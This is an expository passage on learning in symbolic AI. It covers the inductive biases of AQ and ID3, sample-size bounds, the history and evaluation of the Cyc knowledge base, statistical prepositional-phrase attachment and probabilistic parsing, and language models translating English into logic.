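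3. It chooses one of these, say "red", and sets aside every pretty object that the description covers, which here is only A.
4. It repeats the process for B. Since C is also black and a circle, the only suitable description is "big".
5. No pretty objects are left, so AQ joins the two descriptions and outputs the rule that everything big or red is pretty.

There are eight possible objects, and AQ has labelled examples of three. These examples do not logically determine the labels of the other five, so there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to label all eight that agree with the examples.

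AQ uses several biases to pick one of them. It assumes that size, colour and shape are enough to decide whether something is pretty. It prefers the most general rule, so it rejects "small red square or big black circle", which only lists the examples. It also prefers fewer alternatives, so it rejects "big, red or square".

That leaves "big or red" and "big or square", which classify a small red circle and a small black square differently. The arbitrary choice of "red" in step 3 determines which one results.

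ID3 reaches the same two rules differently. Metfessel and O'Rorke explain that it first splits the objects on the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty on average, measured by entropy. With two classes, entropy is 0 for a group whose members all belong to one class and 1 for an evenly split group. Splitting on colour puts A alone, with an entropy of 0, and leaves B and C together, with an entropy of 1. The average over the three objects is 2/3. Size and shape also give 2/3, so the three attributes tie. Whichever attribute ID3 uses first, the finished tree is equivalent to either "big or red" or "big or square".

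A preference for short rules can raise or lower accuracy. In tests of AQ15, cutting the breast cancer rules from 41 alternatives to two raised accuracy slightly, from 66% to 68%. Cutting the rules for locating tumours from 104 alternatives to 20 lowered accuracy from 39% to 29%.

### How many examples a rule needs

The bound from the seed-tray example works for any finite set of candidate rules:

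m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner may choose from, and ln is the natural logarithm. As before, m is the number of examples, ε is the tolerated error on new cases, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding that error.

Suppose each case has ten yes-or-no attributes and a rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A rule can require "yes" for an attribute, require "no" or leave the attribute out, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithms of 59,049 and 1/δ are 10.99 and 3.00, and dividing their sum by 0.1 gives about 140 examples. Each additional attribute adds only about 11 examples.

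The bound requires few examples mainly because each rule must be a single list of conditions. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 different cases. If a rule could divide these in any way, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and the bound would require 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible cases. However, the restriction also prevents the learner from expressing a rule such as "big or red".

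The bound also requires a random sample, but the soybean sample looks deliberately selected, because it has round numbers of 10, 20 and 40 cases. The evidence for AQ11's rules is therefore their performance on the test cases, which had a similar mix of diseases. Nine diseases had only ten test cases each, too few to estimate accuracy reliably for any one of them, and overall accuracy could differ on a farm with a different mix.

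### What a told rule is worth in examples

Telling a learner something can reduce the number of examples it needs. If somebody correctly tells it that five of the ten attributes are irrelevant, only 3⁵ = 243 rules remain, and the bound falls by 55 examples, from 140 to 85.

*Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) describes a program called IOU that is built on this idea. In one illustration, IOU is given rules about what makes something a drinking vessel, such as a flat bottom and a way to grip it, along with five examples: two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can. It uses the rules to exclude the can, ignores the features they already explain, and passes the remaining examples and features to ID3. IOU then concludes that a cup is a drinking vessel with a small volume. Without the rules, ID3 concludes from the same five examples that a cup is anything red, or anything white with a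 handle.

Mooney also tested IOU on a later soybean collection with 17 diseases. With starting rules that were only 50% accurate, the program did about as well after 100 examples as a version of ID3 did after 200.

But those rules came from ID3, not from a pathologist. Mooney had run ID3 on the whole collection, including the test cases, and then deleted a fifth of the features from the rules it produced. In another experiment he kept the test cases out of this process, and IOU's advantage was no longer statistically significant by the time it had 95 examples. Some of the new starting rules were too narrow, and IOU could only narrow them further, so more examples could not correct them.

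### Rules about relations, and programs as rules

AQ describes each object by its own attributes, which is too limited for a rule about how several things are related. Inductive logic programming, a field that took shape around 1990, learns rules of this kind from examples together with a knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base contains the facts that Ann is Bea's parent and Bea is Cal's. The examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cal but not of Bea. A suitable program can learn this rule:

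```
for every x, y and z: if Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z), then Grandparent(x, z)
```

Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, finds such rules by learning from failed attempts. Suppose it tries the rule that every parent of z is also a grandparent of z. This rule fails to cover Ann and Cal, and adding conditions could only make it cover fewer pairs, so Popper discards all the narrower versions without testing them. If a rule wrongly covers Ann and Bea, Popper discards all the broader versions. The learned rule can go straight into a knowledge base, where an inference engine can apply it to families not in the examples.

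The rule can also be a computer program, and newer systems often use a language model to propose candidates. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to suggest changes to programs and automatic tests to score the results. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Anyone can read and check the resulting program. But the preference for trying some programs before others comes partly from the language model's weights, and nobody can state that bias in one line, as Dietterich could for AQ.

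## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

The pathologists' rules covered the diseases of one crop. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began a project to write rules for everyday life, such as the rule that you have to be awake to eat. He named it Cyc, from "encyclopedia". It started at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1995. In *CYC*, Copeland puts the initial budget at $50 million and calls the project the most severe test so far of the hypothesis that a machine can be intelligent by manipulating symbols.

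Lenat planned three stages for Cyc. First, people would enter a large store of common knowledge by hand. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and by talking to people. After it had caught up with what humans know, it would run its own experiments.

### Why the knowledge had to come first

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out to overcome two weaknesses of expert systems. These programs were brittle, meaning that they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Hiltzik (2001) gives Lenat's example of a medical program that is likely to answer "measles" when asked what ails a rusting car. Expert systems also depended on getting rules out of experts, slow work that researchers call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

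A program that learned for itself would avoid the bottleneck, and Lenat had already tried to build one. His 1970s program AM explored mathematics, starting with 78 basic concepts and 243 rules of thumb. It found multiplication, then found division by looking for the inverse. Later it returned to elementary arithmetic and ran out of tasks that its rules rated worth doing. Lenat concluded that a learning program soon uses up the knowledge its author put into it, unless it starts with a very large amount.

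He thought the same was true of reading. Lenat and colleagues discuss two sentences that John McCarthy had suggested to them: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, although neither sentence mentions this. To derive it, a program needs rules such as these:

- People react to an event only if they are aware of it.
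- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must see it or hear about it.
- News about famous people spreads widely, especially to their allies and enemies.

The last rule is needed because if Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would assume that Wellington had heard.

Encyclopedias leave out such rules because their writers assume every reader already knows them. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives further examples: you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A program therefore needs this knowledge before it can understand a text, and cannot get it from the text. Lenat chose to "prime the pump" by entering about a million axioms by hand. He expected reading and machine learning to add the rest, beginning in the mid-1990s.

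Understanding a text may well take a great deal of unstated knowledge, but the argument does not show that people have to type that knowledge in. Few writers mention that sleeping people do not eat, but characters in many stories wake up before they have breakfast, and a statistical learner could pick up that pattern. Lenat did not expect much from this approach because he thought word statistics could not settle what an ambiguous sentence means.

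### One inference, step by step

Cyc's staff write assertions in CycL, a formal language that extends ordinary logic. In CycL, the statement that Socrates is human looks like this:

```
(#$isa #$Socrates #$Human)
```

One of the standard illustrations of Cyc's reasoning concerns a picture with the caption "Someone watching his daughter take her first step". The question is whether the picture shows a smiling adult. In the simpler notation used for Alice and Bob, the knowledge base contains these rules:

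```
if Parent(x, y), then Adult(x)
if Parent(x, y), then Loves(x, y)
if TakesFirstStep(y), then HasBigSuccess(y)
if Loves(x, y) and HasBigSuccess(y), then Happy(x)
if Happy(x), then Smiling(x)
```

The caption supplies two facts, that the watcher is the girl's parent and that the girl is taking her first step. The first two rules imply that the watcher is an adult and loves the girl. Her first step counts as a big success, so the watcher is happy and therefore smiling. Cyc can answer "yes" and print the chain of rules it used. But a person or another program must first translate the English caption into the two formal facts.

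None of these rules is strictly true, since a parent may be happy without smiling. Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default, so the program accepts them unless it finds a better argument against them. The soybean researchers had given their rules numerical weights, and Cyc's builders originally did something similar. Lenat gave this up because nobody knows whether the chance of seeing a person's nose is 0.9998 or 0.9997, and the numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc's builders can assert that one rule is less likely to hold than another, and the program compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

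### Contexts that contradict each other

Cyc's builders put each assertion into a context, which they call a microtheory. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but the whole knowledge base does not. Cyc can therefore hold the statements that Dracula is a vampire and that there are no vampires, which would contradict each other in a single store of true statements. Hiltzik reports that the first belongs to a fictional world and the second to the physical one.

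Contexts also record the assumptions behind an assertion. For the rule about noses, these are that there is enough light and that the observer can see. In the context of total darkness, Cyc can contain the assertion that you cannot see anything. Before Cyc uses a rule from one context in another, it has to add any assumptions that the two do not share to the rule as conditions. The rule about noses therefore gains the condition that there is light, so it does not apply in total darkness.

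Microtheories can inherit from one another. A geometry microtheory, for example, inherits everything in a more general one on mathematics. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy.

### Many specialised reasoners

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general inference engine can combine any assertion with any other, and with millions of assertions most combinations yield nothing useful. Cyc's builders therefore added specialised reasoners that each handle one kind of problem quickly. For example, one deals with categories that exclude each other, and another balances chemical equations. The reasoners post their results in a shared workspace for others to use.

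Cyc had about 20 reasoners in the early 1990s and more than 1,000 by 2017. When it ran out of time on a problem, the programmers often asked an expert how a person would solve it, then added the expert's shortcut to the system. This is speed-up learning, except that the programmers do the learning.

The most general engine became so much slower than the others that the whole system ran faster without it, and Cycorp switched it off in 2010. Lenat had accepted such trade-offs in 1995, when he wrote that the project had given up completeness in return for expressiveness and efficiency. Cyc therefore cannot derive some of what follows from its assertions, however long it runs.

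### Adding one assertion

Typing "Man(Homer)" into MRS took a few seconds. Lenat and colleagues describe a much longer process for encoding their first encyclopedia entry, three sentences about coke, the fuel. One fact was that coke is hard. They first entered its hardness as "high", then noticed that coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamonds or steel, so they needed a predicate that compares coke with other solid fuels.

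An entry on grebes, a family of water birds, gave more trouble. It said that grebes have small wings, which the researchers found could mean six things. For example, the wings might be short compared with a metre stick or with other parts of the bird. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of a typical water bird. The researchers created a separate predicate for each of the six meanings.

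The next decision is how general to make the assertion. The researchers first described irrigation as a process of its own, then saw that nearly everything they had written applied to any kind of transport. They moved those statements to the general concept of transport and left only a few details, such as the pipes and ditches, under irrigation. They could then quickly add evaporation, cloud movement and rain, because each also transports water.

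They also had to add what the entry on coke left out: that any piece of coke is itself coke, that a fuel gets used up, and that people run an industrial process because what comes out is worth more than what goes in. Later versions of Cyc also required choosing a microtheory, which could take a trained person several minutes.

Finally, somebody has to check what the program infers from the assertions. Cyc once had an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and the program concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. The assertion was true, but nobody had entered a rule that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Statements are hard to check because they can combine freely, as McCarthy had wanted. Around 1990 the project estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing.

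### Forecasts and results

Lenat and colleagues first planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated that this would take about 150 person-years. They expected the number of new common-sense concepts needed to fall from dozens per article to about one for every ten articles. They soon shifted their effort from encoding the articles to encoding knowledge that encyclopedias leave out.

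Cycorp published little about its later work. In *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, Liu pieces the record together from talks, news reports and archived web pages.

| Year | Assertions | Effort and money so far | Forecast at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Not given | Not given | Most of a desk encyclopedia within about ten years | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 person-years | High hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | Lenat |
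| 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 person-years, $50 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | Hiltzik; forecast from Liu |
| 2022 | About 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | | Liu |

The number of assertions is a rough measure of what Cyc contains. Lenat points out that Cyc covered about a thousand occupations with a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors", plus one rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. Without that one rule, Cyc would have needed up to a million more rules, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", to have much the same deductive closure.

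With this caution, the table gives some idea of whether adding knowledge became easier. Up to 2001 the project added about 2,800 assertions per person-year, at about $36 each. From then until 2022 it added about 19,000, at about $5 each. That is a sevenfold improvement, but the knowledge first entered by hand was supposed to remove the need for manual entry altogether. Liu also finds a sevenfold fall in cost and suggests it occurred because many later assertions were business rules for particular customers, which are easier to formalise than common sense.

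### Help from the public and the web

In 2001 Lenat hoped volunteers would speed up the work, with a technical board reviewing what they entered. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, which began with 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. The last version, in 2012, had about 2 million facts, but most only sorted things into categories. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

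Players of FACTory, an online game, judged whether statements were true, false or nonsense, and scored points for agreeing with the majority. The majority vote replaced the trained reviewer. Cycorp does not seem to have published how many assertions it gained from the game.

The company also tried to gather knowledge from English text automatically. One system, described in 2006, parsed sentences and then used Cyc to check the results for consistency with what it already contained. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting formal sentences correct. A false statement can be consistent with everything else in the store, as "Man(Zeus)" was, so a person still had to check every sentence, and reviewing assertions replaced writing them as the bottleneck.

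In 2015 Lenat described the pump as 95% primed, with about 15 million assertions. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that he spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said most of what remained to be added belonged to specialized fields such as finance or oncology. But Cyc still could not learn by reading on its own. In 2023 its staff were still checking by hand that each axiom held by default, was general enough and was in the right context.

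### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent two and a half hours testing Cyc with one of its engineers supervising. He told Hiltzik that he was impressed by how Cyc found inconsistencies between databases. But when he tried common-sense questions such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", the program seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he said. Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed this.

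The knowledge base also had gaps. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001), a mailing-list message, summarises Pratt's written report. Cyc had the fact that bread is food but could not infer that bread is not a drink, because nobody had entered the rule that food and drink are normally separate. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It linked lack of food to hunger and to death, but did not link hunger to starvation. Pratt had brought a list of questions but hardly used it, because most were far beyond the program.

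Pratt's visit showed how uneven hand-entered knowledge can be. A single rule about food and drink would have settled the question for bread and every other food, but somebody had to notice that the rule was missing. One short visit cannot measure how much common sense Cyc had, and the knowledge base has grown many times over since. Finney thought it a bad sign that Cycorp had not invited Pratt back, or brought in another outsider, to see the improvement.

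### Cycorp's account of its successes

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents Cyc as an alternative to machine learning. Cycorp argues that machine learning finds correlations but not causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results. Cyc, by contrast, has tens of millions of rules that people wrote and can read.

In 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and about a dozen other systems 300 pages of technical material, then asked them a series of complicated questions. By the company's account, Cyc scored better than all the others put together. Finney thought this result was consistent with Pratt's. The teams had entered the relevant material just beforehand, so the test measured how well a system combines the facts it has, not how much common sense it starts with.

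The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc would turn it into a database query with the doctor's help. Lenat said in 2019 that this work had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. If the figure is right, it is good evidence that general knowledge entered for no particular purpose can be useful in a new field. But the figure comes only from Cycorp, and it does not show that a system built only for the clinic would have done worse.

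Other customers included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told the magazine that techniques that grew out of the project, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. Cycorp stayed profitable for decades, which few expert-system companies managed.

The central claim has had no public test. Liu quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic methods, who wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp was still in business in 2025. Liu wrote to the company that year to ask how large the knowledge base was and whether it had been tried on standard benchmarks, but got no reply.

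### Two explanations

One explanation for why reading never replaced hand entry is that Cyc's approach cannot scale. The project passed its target of a million axioms in the 1990s, and it passed a later target of about 10 million facts some years after the 1995 deadline. Cyc did not begin to learn from text unaided at either point. If there is a critical mass, it is larger than Lenat twice predicted.

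Lenat said the remaining obstacle was translating English into CycL. Liu finds this hard to reconcile with Lenat's original argument that a program needs a large store of common sense before it can understand language. In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, Lenat judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT often understood English better than Cyc did, and he hoped they could do the translating. The chatbots had achieved this understanding without a million hand-written axioms. This is strong evidence against the order of Lenat's plan, though not against the usefulness of a large knowledge base once it exists.

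Liu also suspects that much of what ordinary sentences convey cannot be expressed in CycL. The evidence for this is weaker. It rests partly on finding only four published examples of Cyc's translations from English, all simple. The company was secretive and may have had better ones.

The other explanation is that nobody ever gave a symbolic system as much data as statistical systems had. Language models train on trillions of words, while Cyc had about 30 million assertions after almost forty years. In 2001 Lenat estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million such things, so by that estimate Cyc never held as much knowledge as one person. An assertion contains more information than a word, as the rule about occupations shows, but hardly enough to make up the difference.

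A lack of money does not explain the difference, since Cyc cost $200 million, about twice Liu's figure for training one large neural network. The developers of language models could use text already written for other reasons, whereas a person had to enter each assertion in Cyc. At $5 each, a billion assertions would cost $5 billion. Cyc was short of data mainly because of how it acquired data, so the second explanation largely follows from the first.

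If a program could translate ordinary text into CycL cheaply and with few errors, it could build a knowledge base a hundred times larger, and that would show whether Cyc had only lacked material. But a statistical system would have to read the text first, which reverses the order in which Lenat set out to build Cyc.

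## Word frequencies as hints for a parser

A program that gains facts by reading must work out the structure of each sentence before it can store anything. A parse is one grammatical analysis of a sentence, and a parser is a program that finds parses. Many sentences have several parses, though people seldom notice because one reading usually seems obvious.

### One sentence, two facts

In the sentence "Ann saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" may belong to the verb, in which case Ann looked through the telescope. It may also belong to the noun, in which case the man had it. The two parses would put different facts into a knowledge base:

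```
Phrase belongs to "saw":    Saw(Ann, Man1)    Used(Ann, Telescope1)
Phrase belongs to "man":    Saw(Ann, Man1)    Has(Man1, Telescope1)
```

This ambiguity is structural because every word keeps its meaning and only the grouping changes. Suppose the knowledge base also contains the rule that anyone who has a telescope can see Saturn's rings. If the program picks the noun parse, its inference engine will infer that the man can see them. If Ann had the telescope, that conclusion has no basis, but a person reading the knowledge base would find nothing odd about it.

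### Counting which words go together

In *Structural Ambiguity and Lexical Relations*, Hindle and Rooth (1993) proposed settling such cases by counting how often each preposition occurs with each verb and noun. A program uses these counts as hints for ranking the possible parses of a sentence, but does not store them as facts about the world.

Their worked example is "Moscow sent more than 100,000 soldiers into Afghanistan". Either "into" belongs to "sent", or it belongs to "soldiers", as "from" does in "soldiers from Ohio". The program computes a score:

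score = log₂ [ P(into | send) × P(no preposition | soldier) / P(into | soldier) ]

P(into | send) is the share of uses of "send" with an object in which "into" goes with the verb. The formula includes the middle term because "into" comes straight after "soldiers", so if "into" belongs to the verb, "soldiers" cannot have a prepositional phrase of its own. The noun reading needs no matching term, since the verb may still have another prepositional phrase later in the sentence.

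Hindle and Rooth took their counts from 13 million words of Associated Press news from 1989. "Send" had a count of 1,742.5, of which 86 went with "into", a share of 0.049. "Soldier" occurred 1,478 times, 1,182 of them with no preposition after it (0.800) and one with "into" (0.0007). The verb reading is therefore 56 times as probable as the noun reading (0.049 × 0.800 / 0.0007), and the score is log₂ 56, or 5.81. A score of zero would mean the readings were equally likely, and a negative score would favour the noun.

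To count attachments without already knowing them, Hindle and Rooth started from cases with little doubt. A preposition after a pronoun almost always goes with the verb, as in "sent them into", and a preposition after the subject of a sentence goes with the noun, because no verb has come yet. Their program computed scores from these cases, settled any ambiguous case that scored above 2 or below −2, and repeated this until it could settle no more. It split each remaining ambiguous case equally between verb and noun, which is why the count for "send" is not a whole number.

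Rare words need another adjustment. If a noun has occurred once, with "into" after it, the raw estimate is that "into" always follows it. The program therefore adds one imaginary occurrence to each word's count and assumes that this occurrence behaves like the average noun or verb. If "into" followed 2% of all nouns, the estimate would fall from 1 to (1 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.51. The adjustment hardly matters for a word with thousands of occurrences. With this adjustment, the score for the soldiers becomes 5.87.

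The parser that prepared the text made mistakes. For example, it parsed "probes" as a verb in a sentence about space probes that detected lightning in Jupiter's atmosphere, and so counted the phrase "probe lightning in", which was not in the text. A few such entries do little harm in a table of counts, but each would be a false fact in a knowledge base.

### How often the hints are right

Hindle and Rooth tested the scores on 880 sentences that they had left out of the counts. They first guessed each attachment from the verb, noun and preposition alone, which is all the program uses. Then they read the full sentences and agreed on the right answers. Always choosing the noun would have been right 67% of the time. The program was right 79.7% of the time, and the two researchers' first guesses were right 84.9% and 87.8% of the time.

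The program does better if it may leave weak cases undecided:

| Minimum size of score, positive or negative | Sentences decided | Share of those correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 79.7% |
| 2 | 621 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 478 | 92.3% |
| 8 | 298 | 96.6% |
| 16 | 103 | 99.0% |

Some errors would do no harm in a knowledge base. In "We have not signed a settlement agreement with them", it hardly matters whether "with them" modifies "signed" or "agreement", because people usually sign an agreement with the other party to it. By Hindle and Rooth's classification, about 26 of the program's 179 errors were in sentences where both readings describe much the same situation.

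Other errors occur because the program ignores the noun after the preposition, so it must treat "saw the man with the telescope" and "saw the man with the beard" alike. *Prepositional Phrase Attachment Ambiguity Resolution*, an undated Middlesex University page, reports about 88% accuracy for later systems, which use models that take more account of meaning.

People can also tell a parser which words go together. Hindle and Rooth tried this with the *Collins COBUILD* dictionary, which lists the prepositions that typically go with many nouns and verbs. The dictionary had relevant information for only 257 of the 880 sentences, and choices based on it were right 77.4% of the time. It supplied 4,233 pairs of words, while the news text supplied 76,597. The counts had an advantage because the test sentences came from the same news stories, but much of the dictionary's trouble was poor coverage,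 as it was for Cyc.

Hand-made hints can also go wrong. Hindle and Rooth found 16 cases with a superlative such as "largest" before the noun, and the noun reading was correct in all of them. As an illustration, they suggested making the noun reading 1,000 times more likely in such sentences, which subtracts about 10 from the score. But in "Moscow sent its best soldiers into Afghanistan", this would change the score from 5.87 to about −4.1 and select the wrong reading.

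### A grammar with probabilities

Hindle and Rooth's method handles one kind of ambiguity. A probabilistic grammar can rank whole parses, because every grammar rule has a probability. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

```
Sentence      →  NounPhrase VerbPhrase              1.0
VerbPhrase    →  Verb NounPhrase                    0.7
VerbPhrase    →  Verb NounPhrase PrepPhrase         0.3
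NounPhrase    →  Name                               0.3
NounPhrase    →  Article Noun                       0.5
NounPhrase    →  NounPhrase PrepPhrase              0.2
PrepPhrase    →  Preposition NounPhrase             1.0
```

The probabilities come from a treebank, a collection of sentences for which people have marked the correct parses. If 300 of the 1,000 verb phrases in a treebank consist of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, the rule for that combination gets a probability of 0.3.

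The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. Both parses of "Ann saw the man with the telescope" use the rule for a name once (0.3) and the rule for an article and noun twice (0.5 × 0.5). The probabilities of the words are the same in both parses, so they can be left out of the comparison. The verb parse also uses the longer verb-phrase rule, which gives 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.0225. The noun parse uses the shorter verb-phrase rule and the rule that attaches a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase, which gives 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0105. The verb parse is more probable, with about 68% of the total.

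This grammar would also prefer the verb parse for "the man with the beard", since it has no probabilities for particular combinations of words. Practical systems make a rule's probability depend on the words involved or on the surrounding parts of the parse.

The rules themselves may also come from a treebank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) describes grammars of 10,000 or more rules that programs extract from annotated text, compared with the few hundred a linguist might write. A grammar this large excludes very little. It can parse even a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence, but only by using rare rules, so a low probability marks many of the sentences that a linguist's strict rules would reject.

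### Ranking the parses of a hand-written grammar

The English Resource Grammar separates finding a sentence's possible parses from ranking them. Linguists wrote its rules by hand, and each parse it produces comes with a representation of the sentence's meaning. *The LinGO Redwoods Treebank* (Oepen, Toutanova and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which the grammar listed every parse it allowed for a sentence and a person picked the right one. The researchers then trained statistical models on those choices to rank the parses of new sentences.

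The sentences came from conversations about appointments and travel. They averaged only seven or eight words, yet the grammar allowed an average of about 30 parses per sentence. A few extreme cases raise that average, including one 21-word sentence with 2,220 parses.

A simple probabilistic grammar put the correct parse first for 66.3% of the ambiguous test sentences. Making each rule's probability depend on the part of the parse directly above it raised this to 71.7%. Adding the probabilities of sequences of word types raised it to 74.0%. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of parses grew:

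| Parses allowed by the grammar | Test sentences | Random choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 3,824 | 25.8% | 74.0% |
| 5 or more | 1,789 | 9.7% | 59.6% |
| 10 or more | 1,027 | 5.3% | 51.6% |
| 20 or more | 525 | 3.0% | 45.3% |

These percentages exclude sentences for which the grammar produced no correct parse. The annotator examined about 6,150 sentences and rejected every parse for 608 of them, or roughly one in ten. Ranking cannot help with those sentences, and a program that always stores the top parse would store a wrong one for each of them.

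Linguists have kept extending the grammar. The 2023 release notes for DELPH-IN's *English Resource Grammar* report coverage of 93.77% on 100,000 items and an improvement of about 1% in choosing the right parse.

### Is it statistical learning?

In this design, the grammar determines which parses are possible, and the program uses the counts to rank them and stores only the facts from the top-ranked parse. The counts never serve as premises, so deleting them after the program has finished reading would not change the knowledge base's answer to any query.

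The knowledge base in such a system learns by being told. It gains "Has(Man1, Telescope1)" in one step, from one sentence, just as MRS gained "Man(Homer)". Other parts of the system may still learn statistically.

The parser, however, is a statistical learner by any ordinary definition. Its developers estimated the counts from a sample and judged them by their error on new sentences. Suppose two copies of the whole system have the same grammar and assertions, but one has counts from newspapers and the other from astronomy magazines. They could read the same sentence about Ann and store different facts. An observer who knew only their assertions and input could not predict which facts they would store, which was Dietterich's sign of inductive learning.

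So the system as a whole learns inductively, even though the frequencies never become facts. The sentence allows both readings, so the program makes an inductive leap when it chooses one.

The knowledge base does not record the score behind each attachment. Scores of 5.87 and 0.1 both produce a plain assertion, which the inference engine treats as certain. If a program stored one attachment from each of 1,000 sentences like Hindle and Rooth's, about 200 would be wrong and perhaps 170 of those would matter. Deduction makes this worse. If each fact has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs three facts has a 51% chance that all its premises are true.

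Reading more text does not necessarily correct the mistakes. Hindle and Rooth's scores give the same attachment to every sentence containing the same verb, noun and preposition, so the program's readings of ten sentences may agree only because it made the same mistake in all ten.

### Keeping false readings out

A cautious program can skip weak cases. With a minimum score of 2, it would decide about 706 of those 1,000 attachments and get about 80 wrong. With a minimum of 8, it would decide 339 and get about 12 wrong, but it would learn nothing from the other 661.

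Another remedy is to keep both readings by storing the statement that either Ann used the telescope or the man had it. This is safe if the grammar has listed the correct reading, since the engine can then derive only what follows from both. But ten such sentences allow 1,024 combinations of readings, and the 2,220 parses of a single sentence would be unmanageable. The program can instead keep the most likely reading with a confidence score, a number that measures how well supported the reading is.

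A person can choose the reading. An undergraduate with little training did the first round of Redwoods annotation in less than ten weeks, using a tool that presented the differences between parses as simple choices. At that pace, a million sentences would take one person about thirty years. Sending people only the low-scoring cases takes less work, though people may not agree on those either. Even with the full sentence in front of them, Hindle and Rooth found more than 10% of their test sentences problematic.

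The knowledge base can sometimes exclude a reading. If it contains the rule that forks are not ingredients, a program parsing "Ann ate the salad with a fork" can reject the parse in which the fork is part of the salad. *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (Vepstas and Goertzel, 2014) proposes building this into the parser. In this design, grammar rules work like jigsaw pieces. For example, "chased" needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. The parser uses probabilities to prune the arrangements that fit, and relations of meaning can raise or lower those probabilities during parsing.

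This check needs a relevant rule, and there probably is none for the man with the telescope. It can also preserve old mistakes, because the program may reject the correct reading of a new sentence if that reading contradicts a false fact already in the store.

Vepstas and Goertzel wanted a program to learn the grammar from plain text as well, because writing rules by hand and building treebanks both take so much expert work. That would remove the fixed list of possible readings, which language models have since done in another way.

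### Language models as translators

A language model can translate English directly into logic, without a separate parser. Its weights replace both the grammar and the counts. Developers can restrict its output to well-formed formulas, but a well-formed formula may still have the wrong meaning.

Translating a sentence into logic involves choosing symbols and writing a formula with them. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) supplied the symbols and tested only the formula writing. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a formula equivalent to the reference answer for 94% of 159 exercises from a logic course and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with logical translations by experts. Three smaller or cheaper models scored 84–85% on the exercises and 72–74% on FOLIO.

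Many of the reference answers in such collections are wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 items from another part of FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a collection written by GPT-4, and found that about 42% of the formulas in each were incorrect. The guidelines for checking MALLS had allowed "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim", which more naturally means that all turtles do. In a knowledge base, only the statement about all turtles lets the engine infer that a particular turtle has a shell.

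Correcting the answers raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguity. The reviewers found that 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences had more than one defensible translation, even with the symbols fixed. On the unambiguous sentences, Gemma 4 scored 82.7% and 93.9%.

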